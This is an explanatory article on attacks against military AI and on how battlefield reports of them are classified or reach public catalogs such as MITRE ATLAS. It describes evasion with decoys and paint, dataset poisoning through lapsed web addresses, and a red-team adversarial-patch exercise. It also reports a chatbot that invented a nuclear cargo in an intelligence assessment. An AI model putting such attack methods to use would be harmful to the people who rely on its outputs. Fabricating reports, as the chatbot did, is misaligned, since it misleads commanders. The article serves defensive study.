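# Classified reports of attacks on military AI and how they reach threat catalogs

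## Military AI, attacks on it, and the catalogs that record them

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for tasks that once needed a person's judgement, such as identifying a vehicle in a photograph or choosing which intercepted messages someone should read. Most of it now uses machine learning, in which developers adjust the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the right answers for a large set of examples. The finished model works well on inputs that resemble those examples but can fail on others, so an enemy has a reason to supply inputs that differ from them.

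Target recognition is the best-known military use of AI. Project Maven, which the US Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) began in 2017, trained models to find people and vehicles in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. In Ukraine, some small attack drones carry models that keep tracking a target in the last seconds of flight, after jamming has cut the operator's radio link. Sensor fusion, which is less visible, combines radar, infrared, camera and sound data into one estimate of which objects are present and where they are heading. Some fusion programs use learned models, but many older ones use fixed formulas. Behind the front, staff use models to search satellite images for changes, translate intercepts and summarise reports.

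### Evasion, poisoning and spoofing

Evasion means changing what a model receives so that it gives a wrong output. A crew can attempt this without touching the drone, by setting out a heated inflatable tank in view of a drone that searches for the shape and warmth of tanks, or by draping a patterned net over a real tank in the hope that the drone's model will label it a truck or fail to detect it. Decoys are much older than machine learning, and a good one fools people too. A decoy becomes an attack on AI when a model is part of what it fools, and someone who watches a video of the strike afterwards often can't tell whether a model was involved.

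Data poisoning happens earlier, while developers are training the model. Suppose a force retrains its recognition model every month on fresh footage from the front, and the enemy knows this. The enemy leaves decoys in the open for weeks, analysts label them as tanks, and the next version of the model learns to associate the decoys' features with tanks. An attacker may not need to be near the front. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit, keeps a public catalog of attacks on AI that includes a demonstration by researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and other institutions. They examined ten popular datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses. Anyone who buys an address whose registration has lapsed can put new content there, and a developer who later trains on the list downloads that content. For all ten datasets, enough addresses were for sale to make the attack work.

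Spoofing is feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. A common military example is satellite navigation spoofing, in which a ground transmitter sends imitation satellite signals at higher power than the real ones. A drone's receiver locks on to them, and the drone miscalculates its position. Jamming is cruder and drowns out the real signal with noise.

Neither jamming nor spoofing is in itself an attack on AI. An ordinary navigation receiver solves equations that engineers wrote down, so it has no learned model to deceive. Logging every jammed drone as an AI incident would make the interesting cases hard to find among a very large number of routine ones. Spoofing is an attack on AI only when the false signal deceives a model, for example if a learned fusion model takes in a false position and assigns a vehicle to the wrong side, or if an imitation radar echo leads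 a classifier to report an aircraft that isn't there. Jamming can also prepare an attack on AI, since a drone that loses its satellite signal may fall back on an onboard vision model, which the enemy can then deceive with decoys.

MITRE lists a civilian case in which two people in China used a hijacked camera feed to get past the face-recognition service of a Shanghai government tax office. They then sent invoices from a shell company and collected $77 million. The feed deceived a model, so this was both spoofing and an attack on AI.

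### Incidents, techniques and weaknesses

Accounts of such attacks tend not to distinguish between incidents, techniques and weaknesses. An incident is an event, such as a drone striking a decoy on a certain day. A technique is a method, such as building a decoy with the outline and heat of a tank. A weakness is the property of the model that lets the method work, in this case its reliance on outline and heat. Engineers can find a weakness in the laboratory long before anyone exploits it. An army may log dozens of incidents without learning which weakness made them possible, because finding out requires access to the model and usually to its training data.

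Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, sort public sources on attacks against AI into those about vulnerabilities, incidents and adversaries. Their main example of a vulnerability source is AVID, an open database in which they counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports. The AI Incident Database is far larger, with 1,366 distinct incidents as of March 2026, but its volunteers and editors collect harm of every kind, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. An attack incident is narrower, because someone must have interfered with a working AI system. The adversary sources are catalogs of attack techniques, chiefly MITRE ATLAS. Krawczyk and colleagues rate ATLAS and the AI Incident Database as the most mature and reliable of these sources, but call the collection as a whole incomplete.

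Weaknesses have the thinnest public record of the three, and they differ most from their counterparts in ordinary software, where a programmer can usually correct a coding error and ship an update. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a 2026 study by Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues at the research institute RAND, identifies 31 classes of weakness in generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It concludes that most differ fundamentally from software flaws because they arise from the training data and the learning process, and that developers can often patch them only in part. The study is not about target recognition, but a primer from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, makes the same point about machine learning in general. The primer adds that attackers can exploit some of these weaknesses with little or no access to the victim's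 system, as with the inflatable tank. The RAND study also calls for clear cataloging criteria, which do not yet exist.

### MITRE ATLAS

A threat catalog is an organised record of known attack techniques and cases, used to plan tests and defences. Some catalogs are open only to members or to staff with a security clearance, but ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is public. MITRE, which runs federally funded research centres for the US government, modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalog of how intruders break into ordinary computer networks. MITRE (2023) says the contents of ATLAS come from observed attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission to find its flaws.

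The catalog has four main parts. Tactics are the attacker's aims at successive stages, such as reconnaissance or gaining initial access. Techniques are ways to achieve those aims, and some are divided into sub-techniques. Mitigations are countermeasures. Case studies are accounts of particular attacks, with a tactic and a technique assigned to each step. Fourteen of the sixteen tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers how the attacker gets to the model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation such as training a stand-in model to practise on.

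One case study, an exercise from 2020 in which MITRE's own red team attacked a commercial face-identification service, shows how the parts fit together.

| What the team did | Tactic in ATLAS |
|---|---|
| Gathered information about the target model | Reconnaissance |
| Got into the service through a valid account | Initial Access |
| Reached the model through its programming interface | AI Model Access |
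| Queried it to list the people it could identify | Discovery |
| Acquired similar data from open sources | Resource Development |
| Trained a proxy model on that data | AI Attack Staging |
| Used the proxy to work out a visual pattern that would cause errors | AI Attack Staging |
| Printed the pattern as a patch | Resource Development |
| Placed the patch in front of the system | AI Model Access |
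| Caused the service to misidentify people as intended | Impact |

An enemy facing a drone force would go through a similar sequence by other means. It has no account with the drone's maker and no interface to query, but it may recover a crashed drone and copy the model from it, which would give it better access than either. Otherwise, it can train a proxy model on pictures of its own vehicles, find a pattern that defeats the proxy, and hope the pattern also works against the drone. *MITRE ATLAS*, a guide to the catalog by the training company CyberDefenders, treats the level of access as the central variable in attacks on models. MITRE's definition of AI Model Access ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical surroundings from which its data comes, and an army beneath a drone always has at least the latter.

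The vocabulary fits military deception reasonably well, even though MITRE wrote most of it with other targets in mind. The Evade AI Model technique covers any crafted data that prevents a model from correctly identifying its input, though the examples in its description are virus scanners and biometric checks. A sub-technique covers physical countermeasures. MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat data, distributes a copy of it that lists decoys, disguises and printed patterns.

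Each technique in ATLAS has a maturity level, which measures the evidence behind its use. MITRE added this field in September 2025, according to *Updates* (2025), the change log of the ATLAS website. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a realistic test, and "Realized" that a real attacker has used it. Evade AI Model and Training Data Poisoning are both rated "Realized". Because that rating only requires an attack on some AI system, which need not resemble a weapon, it is weaker evidence for a military reader than it looks.

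MITRE now releases a new version of ATLAS every month, so any figure for the catalog's size needs a date. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, and its mitigations are numbered up to 36. Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a security company's guide updated in August 2026, cites MITRE's count of 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. In September 2025 the catalog had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, so techniques and sub-techniques each grew by more than half within a year.

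Much of that growth came from companies. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit a project of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. The project focused particularly on language models and AI agents, which are programs that take actions with little supervision. The sixteen contributors they thank include no armed force. Most are banks and security firms, along with Microsoft, Siemens and the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton.

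The older case studies have a similar slant. Of the first 30, MITRE classes 23 as exercises and 7 as incidents, and none has a military target. Two of the incidents had government victims, the Shanghai tax office and California's unemployment agency. The California agency paid at least $3.4 million to a man who got past an automated identity check by wearing the same wig in his selfie as in the photo on his forged driving licence. This fits the catalog's definition of evasion, but it offers little guidance on the attacks a drone will face over a contested road.

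The slant matters because testers use the catalog to plan their exercises. In July 2026 MITRE added an entry on how to plan an AI red-team exercise. The planner documents the system and its users, agrees on what the testers may touch, and describes the adversary's goals, knowledge and access. The planner then picks techniques from ATLAS and ranks them by likelihood and severity. For a military recognition model, the planner's own side can judge severity. Likelihood depends on what enemies have been doing, and the best evidence of that is in field reports. A tester with the right clearance can ask to see those reports. A small company building the model under an unclassified contract usually can't, and neither can a university laboratory studying the same kind of model. Allied forces may or may not get the reports, although they know the catalog. MITRE's ATLAS team started a NATO exploratory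 team on threats to AI systems in March 2023.

### Classified, controlled and public information

Classified information is information that an authorised official has formally marked because its release could damage national security. The United States uses three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and a reader needs both a clearance at that level and a work-related reason to see the information. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is not classified, but law or policy restricts how staff may share it. Technical data about a weapon is a common example. Public information is what the government has released or never controlled. People outside government often confuse "unclassified" with "public". A single drone strike on a decoy can produce all three kinds of information: a video that a bystander posts online, a maintenance record marked CUI, and a Secret assessment of how often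 the drone's model mistakes decoys for real targets.

This raises two questions. The first is how, if at all, a unit's observation of an enemy attack in the field reaches a public catalog such as ATLAS, or an allied government whose forces may soon face the same attack. The second is what a government does with a weakness it finds in its own models, or in a commercial model that others also use, before any enemy has exploited it. It can tell the developer, or it can keep quiet and perhaps use the weakness against an adversary's systems. The United States has a standing procedure for making that choice about flaws in ordinary software, the vulnerabilities equities process, but it is not obvious that the process covers flaws in what a model has learned.

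## Attacks and deceptions that became public, and how

Some of what armed forces know about enemy deception becomes public without anyone declassifying a report. A satellite company sells a photograph, a Telegram channel posts a video, an official gives an example at a conference or tells a story to an author, or someone shows a reporter a confidential file. Six cases from recent years came out in these ways. One was a test that pitted US Marines against an American detector, and it is the only case in which someone close to the model has said that the model failed. Another involved jamming, with no model to deceive. In the other four, outsiders can see the deception but have to infer its effect on any model.

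### Tyres on the bombers at Engels-2

Engels-2 is a Russian air base for Tu-95 and Tu-160 heavy bombers, about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. Ukrainian long-range drones had attacked it many times by late summer 2023, when commercial satellites photographed bombers there with a dark covering on their wings and fuselages. The first images were too coarse to identify the covering, but later ones showed tyres. Pictures of other aircraft under tyres, including an Su-34 combat jet, then appeared on Telegram.

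Some observers took the tyres for makeshift armour against drones. *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack*, published by the defence news site The War Zone, suggested instead that the tyres might break up an aircraft's infrared signature and so confuse missiles that find their targets by image matching, though it added that nobody knew how well this worked. Such a missile has a camera in its nose. Near the end of the flight, it compares the camera's picture with stored reference images and steers towards whatever matches. Radio jamming can't stop this, because the matching needs no radio signal, so a defender has to change what the camera sees. By then Ukraine had begun to receive Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles, which carry infrared cameras of this kind, and had reportedly put an infrared camera in a land-attack version of its own Neptune missile.

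None of this shows that the missiles use machine learning. A seeker can match images by using fixed formulas to compare blocks of pixels, and Storm Shadow entered service in the early 2000s, well before the methods that now dominate image recognition. If the seekers work that way, the tyres are camouflage rather than an attack on AI.

The connection to AI rests mostly on a remark made a year later by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. On 13 September 2024 she spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, about Desert Sentry, an experiment with computer-vision models that troops could retrain without an engineer. According to the transcript, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (CSIS, 2024), Moore worried that a model might be updated only twice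 a year while the enemy changed its vehicles or threw tarpaulins over them. She gave what she called the "classic unclassified example", saying that many computer-vision models have difficulty identifying a plane from above when there are tyres on its wings. If retraining takes six months, the enemy can replace the tyres with something else the next day and the model fails again.

Moore did not mention Russia, Engels or any missile in that passage, and she gave no figures. The same day, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented her remark as US military confirmation of the tyres' purpose. It is reasonable to think she meant Russia, since no other air force was known for putting tyres on its bombers. But her statement about what confuses "a lot of" models does not establish what the Russians intended, still less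 what happened to any missile. Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) went further than her remark supports, stating that senior technology officials at Central Command confirmed that the tyres did confuse the computer-vision models of Ukrainian cruise missiles.

The public does not know which weapons the Russians meant to counter, whether any missile missed because of the tyres, or how far detection rates fell in the models Moore was thinking of. She called her example unclassified, which suggests there are others she could not use, though she did not say so.

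The satellite images also showed silhouettes of Tu-95s painted on the tarmac at Engels-2, beside a real Tu-95 covered in tyres. At a Russian naval base, someone had painted the outline of a submarine and added a fake sail, the tower that rises from a submarine's hull. The War Zone thought both were probably there to lure imaging seekers away from real targets. Again, the photographs show the decoys, but what they were meant to fool is a guess, though a good one.

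### Striped trucks and dummy gun crews

In late May 2026, Ukrainian channels published pictures of Russian military KamAZ and Ural trucks with black and white zebra stripes. The stripes resemble the "dazzle" paint that the Royal Navy used from 1917 to make it harder for German submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. The trucks' stripes were presumably meant to mislead the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine had been flying since the spring against supply traffic up to 200 kilometres behind the front.

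The Hornet drone costs a reported $6,000, according to *Zebra Trucks*, a June 2026 article by the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL). The operator selects an object, which the drone's software may already have flagged, and the drone then flies the attack itself. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian news report that draws on the British newspaper The Telegraph, adds that the developers trained the drone on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. Stripes on a truck could therefore interfere at two points. The model might fail to flag the truck, leaving the operator to spot it unaided, or it might lose track of the truck after the operator had selected it. The second failure would be more serious for Ukraine because the drone may by then be flying without a person's help.

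RFE/RL asked two outside experts whether the paint could work, and both thought it could. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, said a pattern missing from a model's training images would certainly affect its performance. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint pushes a truck "out of distribution", meaning it no longer resembles the examples the model learned from. He expected any one paint scheme to be useful only briefly. Developers would need thousands of images of striped vehicles to retrain the model, and the Russians could then change the paint again. Pictures of a truck with a swirling pattern had already appeared. Gregory Allen, who chaired the CSIS event, had passed on a colleague's view there that Russian tactics change every week, so models that don't change as fast will fail.

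Defence Express, a Ukrainian military analysis site quoted by Vesti.bg, argued that the painted stripes would make little difference once a person had the truck in view. If the drone carries a thermal camera, the operator may not even notice them. Libertad Digital also notes that the heat comes from the engine whatever colour the truck is, and that black and white stripes make a truck easier for a human observer to find. On this view, the stripes might help against one kind of model but would certainly be a disadvantage against everyone else. Whether they are worth using depends on how much of the searching the model does, which neither side has made public.

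A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that the Russians keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting to it. He had "no comment on the specifics", and he said that a human always authorises a strike. His answer is evidence that Ukraine takes the camouflage seriously enough to respond, but it doesn't show whether a Hornet ever ignored a striped truck or lost track of one, and he had an obvious reason not to tell the Russians if one had. Tochnyi, an independent group that works from open sources, located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. That count doesn't settle the matter either, because most of the month had passed before the stripes became known, and a comparison would need the number of striped and plain trucks on the road as well as the number hit.

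Russian troops then tried decoys on the same roads. In November 2026 the Ukrainian Telegram channel Exilenova+ posted a twelve-second video of what it described as fake firing positions in occupied territory. Photographs showed pickup trucks carrying mannequins in uniforms and helmets beside mock machine guns, imitating the mobile crews Russia uses to shoot down drones. The channel also reported mannequins in small roadside shelters and dugouts.

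There is little evidence that these dummies are meant to fool AI. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*, the claim began as the channel's own conjecture. *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, relays a report by The Moscow Times, which relied on Russian and Ukrainian monitoring channels. UNN calls the purpose likely and says there is no reliable data on whether the tactic works. Even a film of a drone striking a mannequin would not show whether the model or the operator had made the mistake.

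### Ukraine's decoy launchers and aircraft

Ukraine has used decoys on a larger scale, and Ukrainians have spoken about them publicly. The steel company Metinvest announced in August 2023 that it had delivered 250 replicas of guns and radars to the armed forces. In July 2024 Reuters reported a claim by Mykola Oleshchuk, then head of the Ukrainian air force, that Russian missiles had hit dummy Patriot air-defence systems and dummy combat aircraft. Oleshchuk had an interest in making the claim, which embarrassed Russia and cast doubt on its reports of destroyed launchers, but the attacker has sometimes supplied the proof that its targets were decoys.

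In January 2026 Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, struck what looked like an F-16 fighter at the Kanatovo airfield in central Ukraine, about 200 kilometres from the front. Some Russians celebrated, but the drone's video showed drooping wings and an air intake of the wrong shape. *Neugodno iznenađenje* (2026), an article in the Croatian newspaper Večernji list, says that the aircraft was a rubber or wooden mock-up and that even Rubicon admitted it. The drone was a BM-35, a first-person-view type that a pilot steers by watching its camera feed. If the decoy fooled anyone, it probably fooled people, either the pilot or whoever had picked out the aircraft beforehand. Nobody has reported that a recognition model was involved.

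That gap matters for all decoys. Analysts on either side may use a model to search reconnaissance images, and a model may have been the first to mistake a rubber aircraft for a real one. A video of the final dive doesn't show whether this happened. Attackers' videos are also a skewed sample, because units post what they think are successes. If a drone ignored a decoy or a model rejected one, the unit would have nothing to post.

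### The Marines and the cardboard box

The clearest account of a military model failing comes from a test by its own side. Phil Root, deputy director of the Defense Sciences Office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, described the test to Paul Scharre for Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, published in February 2023. The American military news site Task & Purpose retells the story in *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. DARPA's Squad X programme was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad in a city. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide data. On the seventh day the engineers turned the exercise into a game, in which any Marine who could touch the robot undetected would win.

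Eight Marines tried to avoid detection, and the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, and Root recalled that observers could hear them giggling the whole way. One stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him. The system had learned what people look like when they walk, and none of these Marines looked like that. Scharre calls this mismatch with the training data distributional shift, and Humphreys described the striped trucks in much the same terms.

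The test shows that the model was weak against people who moved in ways it had never seen, but eight approaches are too few to measure how weak. A detector that caught each intruder one time in four would still miss all eight about one time in ten if the attempts were independent. The chance is higher when two intruders share a box, as two of the Marines did. Root's account also leaves out the type of sensor, the kind of model, and whether the engineers retrained it and, if so, what happened. Scharre warned that the test did not show what AI could do in 2023.

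The Marines needed no knowledge of the model's internal workings to beat it, and the Russians who used tyres and paint probably had none either. This is consistent with an earlier RAND study of attacks from the academic literature that aim to hide objects from military AI. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) found many of these attacks infeasible to design and deploy, because they require too much knowledge of the target system or impractical ways of reaching it. The study pointed to long-established techniques outside that literature as an alternative. The public record may still be biased toward simple methods, because anyone can recognise a tyre on a wing, whereas a pattern that an engineer computed to defeat a particular model might look like any other camouflage in a photograph.

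### The leaked assessments of jammed weapons

The most complete figures are for weapons that do not use an AI model. In May 2024 The Washington Post described confidential Ukrainian assessments of how American guided weapons performed under Russian jamming, in a report republished by the Sun Journal. Ukraine's military command wrote the assessments between autumn 2023 and April 2024 and shared them with the United States and other supporters. They covered weapons including the Excalibur artillery shell and the JDAM aircraft bomb, which navigate by satellite and drift off course when a jammer blocks the signal.

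The assessments put Excalibur's success rate at more than 50 per cent in early 2023 and less than 10 per cent some months later. They included a caveat about the later figure, because crews were by then firing far fewer shells and observers did not see where many of them landed. JDAMs arrived in February 2023 and within weeks began missing by between 65 feet and about three-quarters of a mile. The manufacturer supplied a more resistant version in May, but the Russians strengthened their jamming, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, although it stayed above 60 per cent for much of the year. Nearly 90 per cent of GBU-39s, a smaller bomb, hit when dropped from aircraft. Jamming may not be the only cause of the misses, since some Western 155mm shells with other forms of guidance also became less effective, and nobody has said publicly why.

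The Ukrainian officials who discussed the documents with the Post hoped to draw attention to the army's needs, and complained that reaching the manufacturers was slow and bureaucratic. A senior American defence official rejected the complaint and said that fixes had sometimes taken only hours or days. People familiar with the research also showed The New York Times one of the two assessments, on Excalibur and on a ground-launched version of the GBU-39, according to the newspaper's report, which The Japan Times (2024) carried.

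Moore and Humphreys expect recognition models to follow the same pattern, succeeding early and then declining as the enemy adapts. Outsiders can trace that decline for the jammed weapons because they have hit rates over time, the dates of the fixes and the study's caveats about its data. With comparable figures for a Hornet before and after the stripes, they could answer most of the open questions about the trucks.

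### Data poisoning, and errors without an attacker

No confirmed case in which an enemy poisoned the training data of a fielded military model appears to be public. There are many warnings about what an enemy could do. The Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Israel has called data poisoning a major strategic vulnerability, and INSS (2026) stresses that the user of a poisoned system may never see the manipulated material, only its effects in a search result or a recommendation. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, considers how attacks on military AI could affect escalation and trust between states. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* (November 2026) argues that attacks on data could become more dangerous as armed forces come to rely on AI to support decisions.

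The lack of a public case of corrupted training data is weak evidence that nobody has tried it. The tyres and stripes became public because they were visible on camera. A corrupted training set is not, and the people who could find one work for the force that owns the model or for its contractors. It is also not publicly known whether the roadside mannequins have been labelled as gun crews in Ukrainian training data, which would corrupt the data even if the Russians never intended that.

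All the wartime cases above come from Ukraine, where drone cameras and Telegram channels cover the fighting in unusual detail. They are weak evidence of how often similar deception occurs in the Red Sea or around Iran. In the episodes that have become public from American operations in that region, bad information reached commanders, but no enemy is known to have planted it.

In the spring of 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying nuclear weapons components through the Middle East. Aircraft were already in the air when officials found that the report was false. Several sources told CNN about the episode. According to *Ghosts in the machine*, an account of CNN's reporting in the Indian magazine Business Today, an analyst at a special operations headquarters in Hawaii had asked a chatbot to evaluate the ship's manifest. The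 chatbot combined public data with secret signals intelligence and invented the nuclear cargo. Without checking the result, the analyst used AI again to put it into the standard briefing format, which commanders trusted. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government version.

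No account of the episode mentions an adversary, so it does not count as an attack, but it shows why outsiders would struggle to recognise one. A chatbot can produce the same report whether it invents a cargo or repeats one from a forged document, and only records of the system's inputs would distinguish the two cases. Homeland Security Newswire uses the episode to illustrate the risk of mixing intelligence with open sources, which are also the easiest place for a forger to insert material.

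Business Today also describes the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 civilians, over 120 of them children. Citing Bloomberg, it says Pentagon inquiries found that an analyst had recorded years earlier that the former naval site was now a school. The software that held the note was not linked to the main target database, and planners and automated systems went on using outdated imagery. An attacker might hope to cause the same kind of error by planting false data. In this case, it took an official inquiry to trace the error to outdated data.

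### Routes to the public, and what they left out

The details did not come from a government's own published report on the deception in any of the six cases. Most of the tricks became known through camera footage, which shows what the enemy did. Figures on their effect came only from insiders who had seen the results, through Root's account to an author and the leaked Ukrainian assessments.

| Case | Route to the public | Facts missing from the public accounts |
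|---|---|---|
| Tyres on Russian bombers, 2023 | Satellite images and Telegram photographs, then a US official's remark in 2024 | Which seekers or models the tyres affected, and by how much; whether any missile missed |
| Striped Russian trucks, 2026 | Photographs on Telegram and other social media | The Hornet's sensor and model; whether a drone ever missed a truck because of the paint |
| Dummy Russian gun crews, 2026 | Telegram video and photographs | Whether drones attacked them; whether a model or a person made the choice |
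| Ukrainian decoy launchers and aircraft, 2023–2026 | Statements by a company and the air force chief; the attacker's own video | Whether a recognition model had any part in choosing the targets |
| Marines against DARPA's detector, told in 2023 | A DARPA official's account in a book | Type of sensor and model; results after any retraining |
| Jamming of US guided weapons, 2023–2024 (no model deceived) | Leaked Ukrainian assessments | Exact success rate of the later Excalibur shells; why shells with other guidance also got worse |

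## How a battlefield report becomes classified

US rules allow officials to classify most of the kinds of facts missing from those public accounts, such as hit rates, sensor types and model versions. Whether they do so usually depends on decisions made before the attack. Suppose an American unit flies attack drones with an onboard detector for missile launchers, and the enemy sets out plywood copies. After 40 strikes, the unit reviews the video and finds that 12 of the drones hit plywood. An officer has to write a report on this, and it needs a classification marking at the top of the page.

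### The legal test

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for federal classification. It was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government, cited it as the source of those rules in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

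Under the order, information can be classified for the first time only if it meets four conditions. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must fall into one of eight categories. The official must conclude that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. Information is classified as Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage" and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". An official in significant doubt about whether to classify information should leave it unclassified, and one in doubt about the level should choose the lower.

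Under the implementing regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Classification standards*, the official need not write the damage down at the time, as long as they can support the decision in writing later.

Four of the eight categories fit the decoy report. The strikes concern weapons systems and operations, and the detector's mistakes are vulnerabilities of a system. If the unit has an intercepted phone call, that falls under intelligence sources and methods. Anything an ally supplied in confidence is foreign government information. The order presumes that disclosing this last kind of information would cause damage, so the official doesn't have to show that it would.

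The order forbids officials to classify information to hide inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. A commander can't lawfully mark the report Secret just because wasting 12 drones is embarrassing. But the report also reveals a weakness the enemy could exploit, which is a lawful reason to classify it.

Few people can make an original classification decision. Hundreds of officials hold the authority, according to an Air Force notice described in Executive Gov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Everyone else classifies derivatively, which means they repeat or summarise information that is already classified, or apply the markings in a classification guide. They need no authority of their own, but they must respect the original decisions and carry the markings forward. The officer with the plywood report is almost certainly classifying derivatively.

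### What a classification guide settles in advance

A classification guide is essentially a table of facts about a programme, with a marking for each. An official with original classification authority signs it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) put the number of guides in use across the government in early 2010 at more than two thousand, and described them as the classification system's detailed operating instructions.

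*Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), a Department of Defense manual, gives the current instructions for writing these guides. Officials must issue a guide as early as practical in a programme's life. For a drone, that normally means during development, long before an enemy has built anything to fool it. Each line of the guide's table gives a fact, its classification level, the legal reason for classifying it, and a date or event for declassification. The manual bans ranges such as "Unclassified to Secret" because vague guidance leaves users to interpret it themselves.

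Guide writers answer a set of questions to decide what belongs in the table. Several closely match the plywood problem, including where the weak spots are, how often the system fails, and whether knowing a weakness would help someone plan countermeasures. The manual also lists items to consider, including failure rates, limitations, miss distance and countermeasures, with decoys as the first example of the last. The lists suit hardware better than software. They include burn rate and centre of gravity but have no entry for training data or model weights, so whoever writes a guide for a learned detector has to decide how those fit.

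The manual comes very close to the invented case in a table about intelligence reporting. It says that reports revealing how well decoys or deception work merit protection, because an adversary who learns what the United States has noticed will hide things better. A unit's review of its own video isn't strictly an intelligence report, but an official drafting the drone's guide would have little reason to treat it more leniently.

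An invented line from that guide might read "Rate of false detections, by target type and viewing conditions: Secret." For every classified line, the manual requires the guide's author to explain why the information is valuable, what damage disclosure would do, and how a user can address the subject without classified detail. For this line, the last explanation might be "The detector's performance varies with conditions." If the author enters "N/A" instead, nobody can discuss the subject at the unclassified level. A public catalog could include only what that statement permits.

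When the officer opens the guide, an official has already decided whether publishing false detections in general would cause serious damage, perhaps years earlier and without plywood in mind. Nobody asks the question again for "12 of 40". The officer may challenge the marking, but under U.S. Central Command's *Classification Guide* (2012), a real guide for American operations in the Middle East, the information keeps its prescribed level until an official with original classification authority rules.

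If no line in a classification guide fits, an official can issue interim guidance by memorandum, and that guidance must be added to a guide within a year. Under the White House order, a person without authority to classify who thinks new information needs classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

Several guides may apply to one report. Central Command's guide covers operations by units in its region, the drone programme's guide covers the drone, and an intelligence agency's guide covers any intercept. Officials must review each guide at least every five years, or sooner after significant changes. Five years is a long time between reviews when engineers may retrain a detector monthly. Rulings by the government's declassification appeals panel can also force a revision, since agencies must write its precedents into their guides, as ISOO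 notes.

The Defense Department is changing how staff look up these decisions. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot within 180 days of the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI-aided tools. Executive Gov reports that if the pilot succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. In late November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) described the aim as making a growing volume of classified material easier to manage. The software could help the officer find the right line faster, but it would not narrow a broadly worded one.

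### Compilation

Under the White House order, facts that are harmless separately can be classified as a set if together they reveal an association that meets the damage test and that no single fact reveals. The Department of Defense manual warns officials against using this rule merely because a lot of information is in one place.

In the invented case, photographs of the plywood launchers are on Telegram, bystanders have posted the dates and places of some strikes, and an unclassified maintenance log shows which software version each drone carried. Anyone who combines the three learns which version misidentifies plywood as a launcher and roughly when a corrected version arrived. A catalog case study is useful because it makes the same kind of connection, linking a technique to a target and a result. An official who has no objection to any single sentence in a draft case study might therefore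 still have lawful grounds to classify the whole.

### Controls on unclassified information

Even if the officer finds that one paragraph of the report is unclassified, U.S. Central Command staff must send it for review by offices such as public affairs or operations security before releasing it. The command states that unclassified status "does not authorize automatic public disclosure".

CUI is the broadest of the lesser controls. The government created it in 2010 to replace a jumble of agency labels, including "For Official Use Only," which still appears in Central Command's 2012 guide. Marking a paragraph CUI doesn't require a finding that its release would damage national security. Besides technical data, CUI may cover details that would help an enemy anticipate operations.

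Technical documents, such as a test report on the detector, also carry a distribution statement that specifies who may have a copy. There are six, lettered A to F. Statement A allows public release. B to E restrict the document to some combination of federal agencies, the Defense Department and their contractors. Under F, all requests go to the office that controls the document. Test results and information about vulnerabilities are standard reasons for a restriction, so a university laboratory without a defence contract will probably be unable to get such a report even if it is unclassified.

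The company that built the detector may also own the model's weights and some of the training images, and the government's licence may not permit sharing them. Federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets without authority commit a crime. The company usually needs the department's approval before it publishes anything about the contract. Since November 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump's new executive order tells federal contractors to check with White House*, contractors must also consult the administration about inquiries from Congress and withhold communications that the White House considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts. This limits what a congressional committee can learn from the company.

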